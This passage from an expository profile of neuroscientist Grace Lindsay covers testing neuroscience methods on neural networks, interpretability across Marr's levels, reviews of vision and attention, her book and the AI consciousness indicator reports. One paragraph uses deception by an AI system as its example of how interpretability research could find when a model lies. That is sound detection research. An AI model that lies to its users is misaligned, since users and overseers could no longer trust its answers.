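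The phrase also appears in the title of *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*, a paper she wrote with David Bau, the interpretability researcher at Northeastern University. The abstract published by Northeastern restates the case for testing neuroscience's methods on artificial networks. It also raises the question of what such tests would teach researchers about the networks themselves, which is closer to Bau's field. The abstract mentions no new experiments.

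In *Grounding Neuroscience in Behavioral Changes using Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2023) proposes that neuroscientists start from changes in behaviour, which are a more definite target for explanation than mental capacities such as memory or attention. The search for the mechanism behind a capacity is often circular, because neuroscientists use the mechanism they are trying to find to decide which behaviours depend on that capacity. If the same individual responds differently to the same input after learning, or while paying attention, researchers can ask which change in neural activity produced the difference.

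Researchers can test a suspected neural change by adding it to an artificial network, as Lindsay and Miller did in 2018. They can also build a network that reproduces a change in behaviour, find the cause inside it, and then look for the same cause in the brain.

The paper reviews other people's experiments and reports no new ones. In one study, researchers tested whether recurrent connections help a network recognise an object by carrying information about its location. They replaced the recurrent signals from one image with those from an image showing the object elsewhere, then compared the loss of accuracy with that from a control replacement. In another, researchers trained thousands of artificial agents to manipulate an object. They silenced units that represented the value of a situation or the choice of action and found that the agents needed them. Recordings and interventions in mice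 then confirmed a role for similar signals.

The mouse experiments matter because studying a network alone can't establish how a brain works. Lindsay accepts that a mechanism found in a network gives only "indirect support" for the same mechanism in the brain, and that most networks are too simplified to explain anything about the physiology of individual cells.

### Offering neuroscience's methods to AI researchers

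The 2023 paper also suggests that neuroscientists borrow from interpretability. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024), with Lindsay and Anna Ivanova of Georgia Tech as senior authors, proposes that interpretability researchers borrow Marr's three levels of analysis from neuroscience. For a cash register, the computational level is what it does, which is addition. The algorithmic level is how it represents numbers and carries digits, and the implementation level is the machinery that performs those steps.

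Their main example is deception by an AI system. At the computational level, researchers would define deception and find out when the system lies. At the algorithmic level, they would ask how it represents the truth and combines this with other information to choose an answer. At the implementation level, they would look for the units and circuits involved. Most research, He and colleagues found, had gone into implementation, with some on algorithms, while the computational level remained "relatively underexplored". Without work at that level, researchers could trace a circuit in detail and still misunderstand the task it performs.

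The paper proposes a framework and surveys methods, but reports no new experiments. It began as a small AI safety project. Zhonghao He, its first author, asked donors on Manifund for $600 a week for four to eight weeks of work. His proposal, *mapping neuroscience and mechanistic interpretability*, lists Lindsay as an "anchor author". In it, he warned that the comparison between the fields might turn out superficial. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who backed the request, expected some useful techniques from neuroscience but thought much of it would be irrelevant to his work.

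If, as Lindsay argued earlier, neuroscientists don't know how well their tools work on brains, AI researchers have reason to be cautious about adopting them. Lindsay Lab acknowledges that the tools may help to interpret artificial networks only if they give researchers an accurate understanding they can act on.

### The dispute over "model organisms"

Some researchers now call artificial networks "model organisms", a term that biologists use for species such as mice and fruit flies. Marc Coutanche, a psychologist at Rice University, objects to this in The Transmitter's *Reserve the term ‘model organism’ for biological systems* (2026). He cites as an example a 2024 paper that described deep networks as "different model organisms". He argues that the label could distort funding priorities and that it disregards the explanatory power of living species' shared evolutionary history. He does not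 oppose using networks to study the brain.

His essay is not a reply to Lindsay, and her proposal does not depend on the label. It relies on a network meeting a tool's assumptions, which does not require the network to share ancestry with the brain. Shared evolution matters more when a researcher infers that the brain uses a mechanism found in the model, an inference Lindsay also treats with caution.

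In The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Mariya Toneva defends the label on the grounds that researchers did not design the mechanisms inside large AI models and have to discover them, as with an animal. She gives an example of the kind of error that worries Lindsay. A common method scores a language model by how well its activity predicts brain recordings. Models trained only on text, without any speech, scored well for the auditory cortex. Toneva's group suspected that the scores reflected the number of letters in each word, which usually rises with the number of sounds. When the researchers disrupted the model's information about word length, it could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex. The high score was therefore not evidence that the model processed speech as the brain does.

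### Attention in vision-language models

In 2023, Lindsay's lab advertised a two-year post for someone to model attention or test neuroscience's methods on artificial networks (World Wide, *Prof Grace Lindsay*). The lab describes this testing as active work, but the key paper on its research page is still the 2022 proposal.

In December 2025, Lindsay began recruiting for a two-year project on vision-language models, large AI systems that process images and text together. In *Postdoc on attention in VLMs at NYU*, Lindsay (2025) describes the project's subject as the models' ability to selectively process relevant sensory information, which is attention in the biological sense. According to Lindsay Lab's *Blog*, the project aims to study what the models' attention can and cannot do, using methods and concepts from neuroscience and psychology. Unlike the VGG-16 study, which added a mechanism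 from the brain to a network, this project examines abilities the models may already have. The lab's blog and research page do not report any results from the project.

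## Reviews, a popular book and papers on AI consciousness

In 2020, during her London fellowship, Lindsay published two reviews that compare artificial networks with the brain, one on vision and the other on attention. She wrote a popular book soon afterwards and later joined a group that examined whether AI systems could be conscious.

### Convolutional networks as models of vision

*Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (Lindsay, 2020) treats these networks as mechanistic models, meaning that their outputs should match human answers and their parts should correspond to parts of the brain. Some of the resemblance is by design. In the mid-twentieth century, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found two kinds of cell in the cat's primary visual cortex. Simple cells respond to a bar of a certain orientation in one place, and complex cells respond to that orientation in several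 nearby places. Kunihiko Fukushima built both kinds into a layered model in 1980, and modern networks use the same arrangement. Their filters act like simple cells, and a "pooling" step, which keeps the strongest response in each small neighbourhood, acts like complex cells.

Lindsay looks for similarities between networks and the visual system that engineers didn't build in, because built-in ones can't show that the two work alike. In a 2014 study, researchers showed the same images to monkeys and networks, then used the networks' units to predict the firing of the monkeys' neurons. The networks that recognised objects better also predicted the firing better. Other researchers used a network to design images that would make particular neurons fire as much as possible. The images looked unnatural, but they raised the neurons' firing above its normal rates.

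The networks differ from human vision in several ways. Blur, noise and hidden parts usually harm a network's performance more than a person's, and training on one type of noise doesn't help with others. Networks also rely too much on texture and too little on shape. They resembled biological vision in only about half of a set of tests drawn from the psychology of vision. Better-than-human accuracy also counts against them, because a model of human vision should make the mistakes people make.

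Convolutional networks also differ from the brain in structure. They copy one set of filters across the whole visual field, which the brain has no known way to do, so it must develop similar detectors in each place through genes or experience. The brain probably doesn't learn by backpropagation, though Lindsay points out that computational neuroscientists often fit a model's parameters by methods that no animal uses. She thinks a network that lacks biological detail is an abstract model but not necessarily a poor one.

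The review also offers some support for her belief that a trained network can be described more briefly than by listing all its connections. In one study, researchers could predict up to 95% of a model's weights from the other 5%.

### Two meanings of attention

*Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* (2020) defines attention as "the flexible control of limited computational resources". The definition is broad enough to cover staying alert, moving the eyes, choosing what to remember and switching between tasks. Lindsay wrote the review mainly to give AI researchers ideas from biology.

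Machine translation was an early use of attention in artificial networks. Earlier translation networks had to squeeze every sentence, however long, into a list of numbers of fixed length. With attention, the network keeps a separate list, or vector, for each word of the original. Before it produces each word of the translation, it scores the original words for relevance, turns the scores into weights and combines the vectors:

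weight of a word = exp(its score) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all the words

context = sum of (weight × vector) over all the words

If three words score 2, 1 and 0, for example, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights always add up to one, so a larger weight on one word leaves less for the others. This makes attention a limited resource, as in Lindsay's definition.

Those translation networks were recurrent. The transformer, introduced in 2017, replaced recurrence with "self-attention", in which all the words of a sentence weight one another in parallel. Transformers soon became the standard, but Lindsay argues that self-attention is less like biological attention than the older method was. The brain relies on recurrence to select what matters, and self-attention has no obvious top-down signal to direct selection according to the task. The closest parallel she finds in psychology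 is priming, in which reading "hospital" makes people recognise "doctor" faster.

Networks and brains are most alike in visual spatial attention. Some networks process small parts of an image one after another, much as the eyes jump around a scene. Others reweight regions of an image they have already processed, as people do when they attend to something without looking at it. General alertness has no obvious counterpart in networks. In the brain, attention also makes neurons fire more synchronously, which strengthens a signal carried by noisy cells, but a standard artificial network doesn't have that noise.

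Lindsay also asks whether engineers should copy the weaknesses of human attention. In the attentional blink, for example, people often miss a second target that appears soon after a first. She suggests this lapse may be useful because it gives the brain time to deal with the first target.

### *Models of the Mind*

Lindsay began blogging and podcasting during her doctorate, which let her explore subjects outside her own research. Her blog and her podcast, *Unsupervised Thinking*, led to other writing and then to *Models of the Mind* (2021), a 400-page popular book on how physics, engineering and mathematics have shaped the study of the brain. When it announced the book, the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre argued that the brain is too complex to understand through words alone.

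Each chapter covers the history, main ideas and current state of one topic, according to the notes to a podcast interview about the book (Brain Inspired, *BI 108 Grace Lindsay*, 2021). The topics include single neurons, memory, perception, movement and learning. Lindsay also introduces chaos, information theory, the mathematics of networks and Bayesian inference, and keeps most of the equations in an appendix.

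Alasdair Hunter, who reviewed the book for the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, picked out the chapter on reinforcement learning as one of his favourites. It begins with Ivan Pavlov's conditioning experiments and moves on to Richard Bellman's method for solving problems that involve a series of decisions. Bellman defined the value of each state in terms of the next:

value of a state = reward + value of the next state

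Suppose a rat is three steps from food worth 10 points, and each step subtracts 1 point. The position one step from the food is worth −1 + 10 = 9, the one before it 8 and the starting position 7. A rat that knows these values can reach the food by always moving to the neighbouring position with the highest value, without planning the whole route. The chapter ends with a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games. Lindsay concludes that reinforcement learning is one of the few subjects on which neuroscientists have come close to explaining the brain at all three of Marr's levels.

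Elsewhere in the book, she considers how far a modeller should simplify. One example is John Hopfield's 1982 model of associative memory, which retrieves a whole memory from part of it. Each unit has the value 1 or −1, depending on whether one component of a memory is present, and the units repeatedly update their values according to the connections between them.

In a simple version, the connection between two units is the product of their values in the stored memory. If the memory is (1, −1, 1), the third unit has a connection of 1 to the first and −1 to the second. If the network starts from a damaged copy, (1, −1, −1), the third unit receives (1 × 1) + (−1 × −1) = 2. Because this is positive, the unit switches to 1, which restores the memory.

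Hopfield assumed that the connection between any two units is equally strong in both directions, which isn't true of real neurons. His model still proves that a network can store and complete memories. A model that included every detail, on the other hand, might be too complicated to explain anything. Lindsay concludes that neuroscientists have learned a lot by borrowing from mathematics and physics, but that further progress will require mathematics developed for the biology of the brain.

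Reviewers liked the book. The Popular Science Books blog gave it five stars and noted Lindsay's care in explaining that most physical systems are much simpler than biological ones. The newspaper Morning Star found it "extremely thorough and wide-ranging". Bill Benzon, who has little mathematical training beyond high school, wrote in *Models of the Mind @ 3 Quarks Daily* (2021) that readers don't need much mathematics to enjoy it. Hunter called it lively and had only mild reservations. He pointed out that the book is more about the brain than the mind, and thought that leaving out the equations could have spoiled it if someone else had written it. He also noted that Lindsay briefly describes some recent theories of consciousness at the end and suggests how unsatisfactory they are.

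### A method for assessing AI consciousness

Two years later, Lindsay and 18 others co-authored *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long et al., 2023). The report uses theories of consciousness to assess AI systems. It is concerned with subjective experience, and a system is conscious in this sense if there is "something it is like" to be that system. The philosophers Patrick Butlin and Robert Long led the project, planned the report and formulated its core ideas, and Butlin drafted most of the text.

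The method starts from computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. If this view is true, a computer could be conscious in principle, and researchers could look for the relevant computations. The authors had different levels of confidence in it and adopted it as a working hypothesis. They then surveyed scientific theories of consciousness and derived 14 indicator properties, features of a system that count as evidence of consciousness according to at least one theory.

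| Source of the indicators | Number | What an assessor looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent processing theory | 2 | Recurrence in perception; organised representations of whole scenes |
| Global workspace theory | 4 | Specialised modules that share information through a workspace of limited capacity |
| Higher-order theories | 4 | Monitoring that separates reliable perceptions from noise and guides beliefs and actions |
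| Attention schema theory | 1 | A model of the system's own attention that helps to control it |
| Predictive processing | 1 | Perception that works by predicting its inputs |
| Agency and embodiment | 2 | Learning to pursue goals; a model of how outputs affect later inputs |

The authors don't commit to any one theory. They argue that a system with more of these properties is a better candidate for consciousness, and that confidence should depend on how closely the system fits a theory, how credible the theory is, and how credible computational functionalism is. Suppose someone gives functionalism a 60% chance of being true, gives one theory a 30% chance if functionalism is true, and sees a 50% chance that a system meets that theory's conditions. The theory contributes 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 9%, to the probability that the system is conscious, and other theories may add to this.

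Butlin and colleagues examine how a system works because its behaviour can mislead. A chatbot learns from human writing, so it can describe feelings convincingly whether or not it has any.

In August 2023, the group concluded that no existing system was a strong candidate for consciousness. It had looked at language models such as GPT-4 and at systems that controlled robots or virtual bodies, including a virtual rodent from a team led by Josh Merel, Lindsay's co-author on the 2021 comparison of learning methods. In an early version of the report, the group also wrote that there were "no obvious barriers to building conscious AI systems". It soon narrowed this to the more cautious claim that there were no obvious technical barriers to building systems that satisfy the indicators, since such a system might still not be conscious.

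The report credits Lindsay by name with one part, a box on attention. In it she repeats her argument that self-attention is only loosely related to biological attention and applies it to two of the theories. In global workspace theory, information becomes conscious through "ignition", an all-or-nothing event that makes it available throughout the brain. Self-attention uses only graded weights and has nothing like ignition. It also lacks the built-in model of its own attention that attention schema theory requires. She concludes that if these theories are right, self-attention may not be enough for artificial consciousness.

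### Checking a chatbot for recurrence

According to recurrent processing theory, a first sweep of activity through the visual areas can extract features from a scene without conscious experience. People consciously see the scene only when later areas send signals back to earlier ones. In experiments that support the theory, researchers interrupt this later processing with a second image or a magnetic pulse.

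A computer doesn't need a physical loop to perform the same computation. A recurrent network repeatedly applies one rule:

new state = f(previous state, new input)

An engineer can replace the loop with a chain of layers that all use the same rule f and get identical results. Butlin and colleagues call this algorithmic recurrence and accept it as an indicator, partly because standard AI software simulates networks without giving each unit its own piece of hardware.

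In a chatbot with a standard transformer architecture, text passes through the layers in order, and the last layer outputs a prediction of the next word or part of a word. No layer sends information back to an earlier one during this pass. The layers also have different weights, so the pass isn't one layer applied repeatedly. Butlin and colleagues therefore judged that transformers are not recurrent. In his late 2025 essay *The New AI Consciousness Paper*, Scott Alexander came to the same conclusion about the transformers behind GPT, Claude and Gemini. This conclusion holds for a newer model only if the developer has kept this architecture, which outsiders often can't check.

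One objection is that a chatbot adds each new word to the text and then processes the whole text again. Chatbots that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer depend heavily on this loop. The objection came up at a panel at NYU on 5 September 2023 with Butlin, Long, Lindsay and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Butlin answered that any system whose outputs affect its later inputs has this kind of external loop, while global workspace theory requires one inside the system.

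Lindsay agreed that the difference matters but added a warning from neuroscience. A researcher who could record only the activity of a chatbot's units over time might conclude that the chatbot was recurrent, because activity at one moment would be correlated with activity at the next. That conclusion would be wrong if a theory depends on the architecture that produces the activity.

Recurrence is only weak evidence of consciousness, though a system without it is a much worse candidate. Many ordinary networks are recurrent, and Alexander thinks Mamba, a language-model architecture from 2023, probably is too.

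### Does consciousness require a living body?

The neuroscientist Anil Seth has suggested that only living things may be conscious. They maintain themselves by repairing their tissues and regulating their temperature and chemistry. Seth sees a similarity between this process and the way the brain constantly adjusts to reduce errors in its predictions. If consciousness depends on self-maintenance, a computer could meet every indicator and still have no experience.

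Butlin and colleagues reply with a thought experiment about two systems. One works to stop an energy reading from falling too low because it needs the energy to survive. The other performs exactly the same computations, but an outside operator supplies its power, so it would survive even if the reading reached zero. If computation is what matters, the two must be alike in consciousness, even though only one maintains itself. They could have written an indicator about a system's internal processes alone, but they thought this would miss the point of the theories that emphasise self-maintenance. They also doubt that pursuing one's own survival is special compared with pursuing other goals.

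This reply shows that Seth's view conflicts with computational functionalism, but not that he is wrong. The authors acknowledge that if functionalism is false, their indicators may not be good evidence of consciousness in AI. At the panel, Long put his confidence in functionalism at about 70% and said he found Seth's arguments compelling.

### The later paper

*Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* appeared online in the journal Trends in Cognitive Sciences in 2025 and in print in June 2026. Lindsay was one of its 20 authors. The philosophers Tim Bayne and David Chalmers, who had taken part in discussions for the 2023 report, joined as authors, and the neuroscientist Chris Frith was no longer an author.

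The 2025 paper concentrates on the method. It presents indicators as a way to work out what "existing or future" theories imply for AI, so the list of indicators can change as the science does. According to Alexander, it leaves the assessment of particular systems to the 2023 report, so it does not update that report's verdict for newer models.

Alexander praised the work but argued that the theories explain which information a person can use and report, which is a different kind of consciousness from having experiences. He imagined a company in which ten employees email reports to a boss, who sends decisions back to all of them. This seems to meet the conditions of global workspace theory, but few people would think that the company has experiences. Alexander presented this as a criticism of the later paper, but the passage he quoted on global workspace theory comes from the 2023 report.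 That report had acknowledged that a loose reading of a theory could count very simple systems as conscious, and that the evidence doesn't settle how strict a reading should be.

### Lindsay's own remarks

Lindsay commented most fully on the subject at the 2023 panel. She said that she was not a consciousness researcher and had no stake in any of the theories. She thought the science of consciousness was still at an early stage and its theories were far from final. She noted, as Alexander later did, that experiments mostly measure what people report about their experience. Researchers look for patterns of brain activity that accompany those reports, often without claiming that the activity causes the experience.

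She also pointed out that neuroscientists had developed the theories by studying humans and animals, and had not meant them as tests for machines. Neuroscientists try to reduce the brain to a few principles, which can look surprisingly simple when written as requirements for a computer. She thought writing them this way could help neuroscientists, because turning an idea into equations or code often reveals what is missing from it. Each theory's proponents could ask whether they would accept that a machine with the listed properties was conscious.

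Lindsay said her gut feeling was that computational functionalism was largely correct, but she acknowledged that consciousness might require more than the right computations. Unlike Bengio, who put his confidence at 99.99%, she gave no number. She felt that science was "several paradigm shifts away from really understanding all of this".

Lindsay argued that if an AI system seems conscious to people, society has to consider the effects of telling them how they may treat it, even if nobody knows whether it is conscious. Letting people abuse a humanlike robot might give them a harmless outlet, or it might teach them to value conscious life less. She doubted that knowing for certain whether a system is conscious would settle how to treat it, because a conscious machine very different from a human might need completely different treatment.
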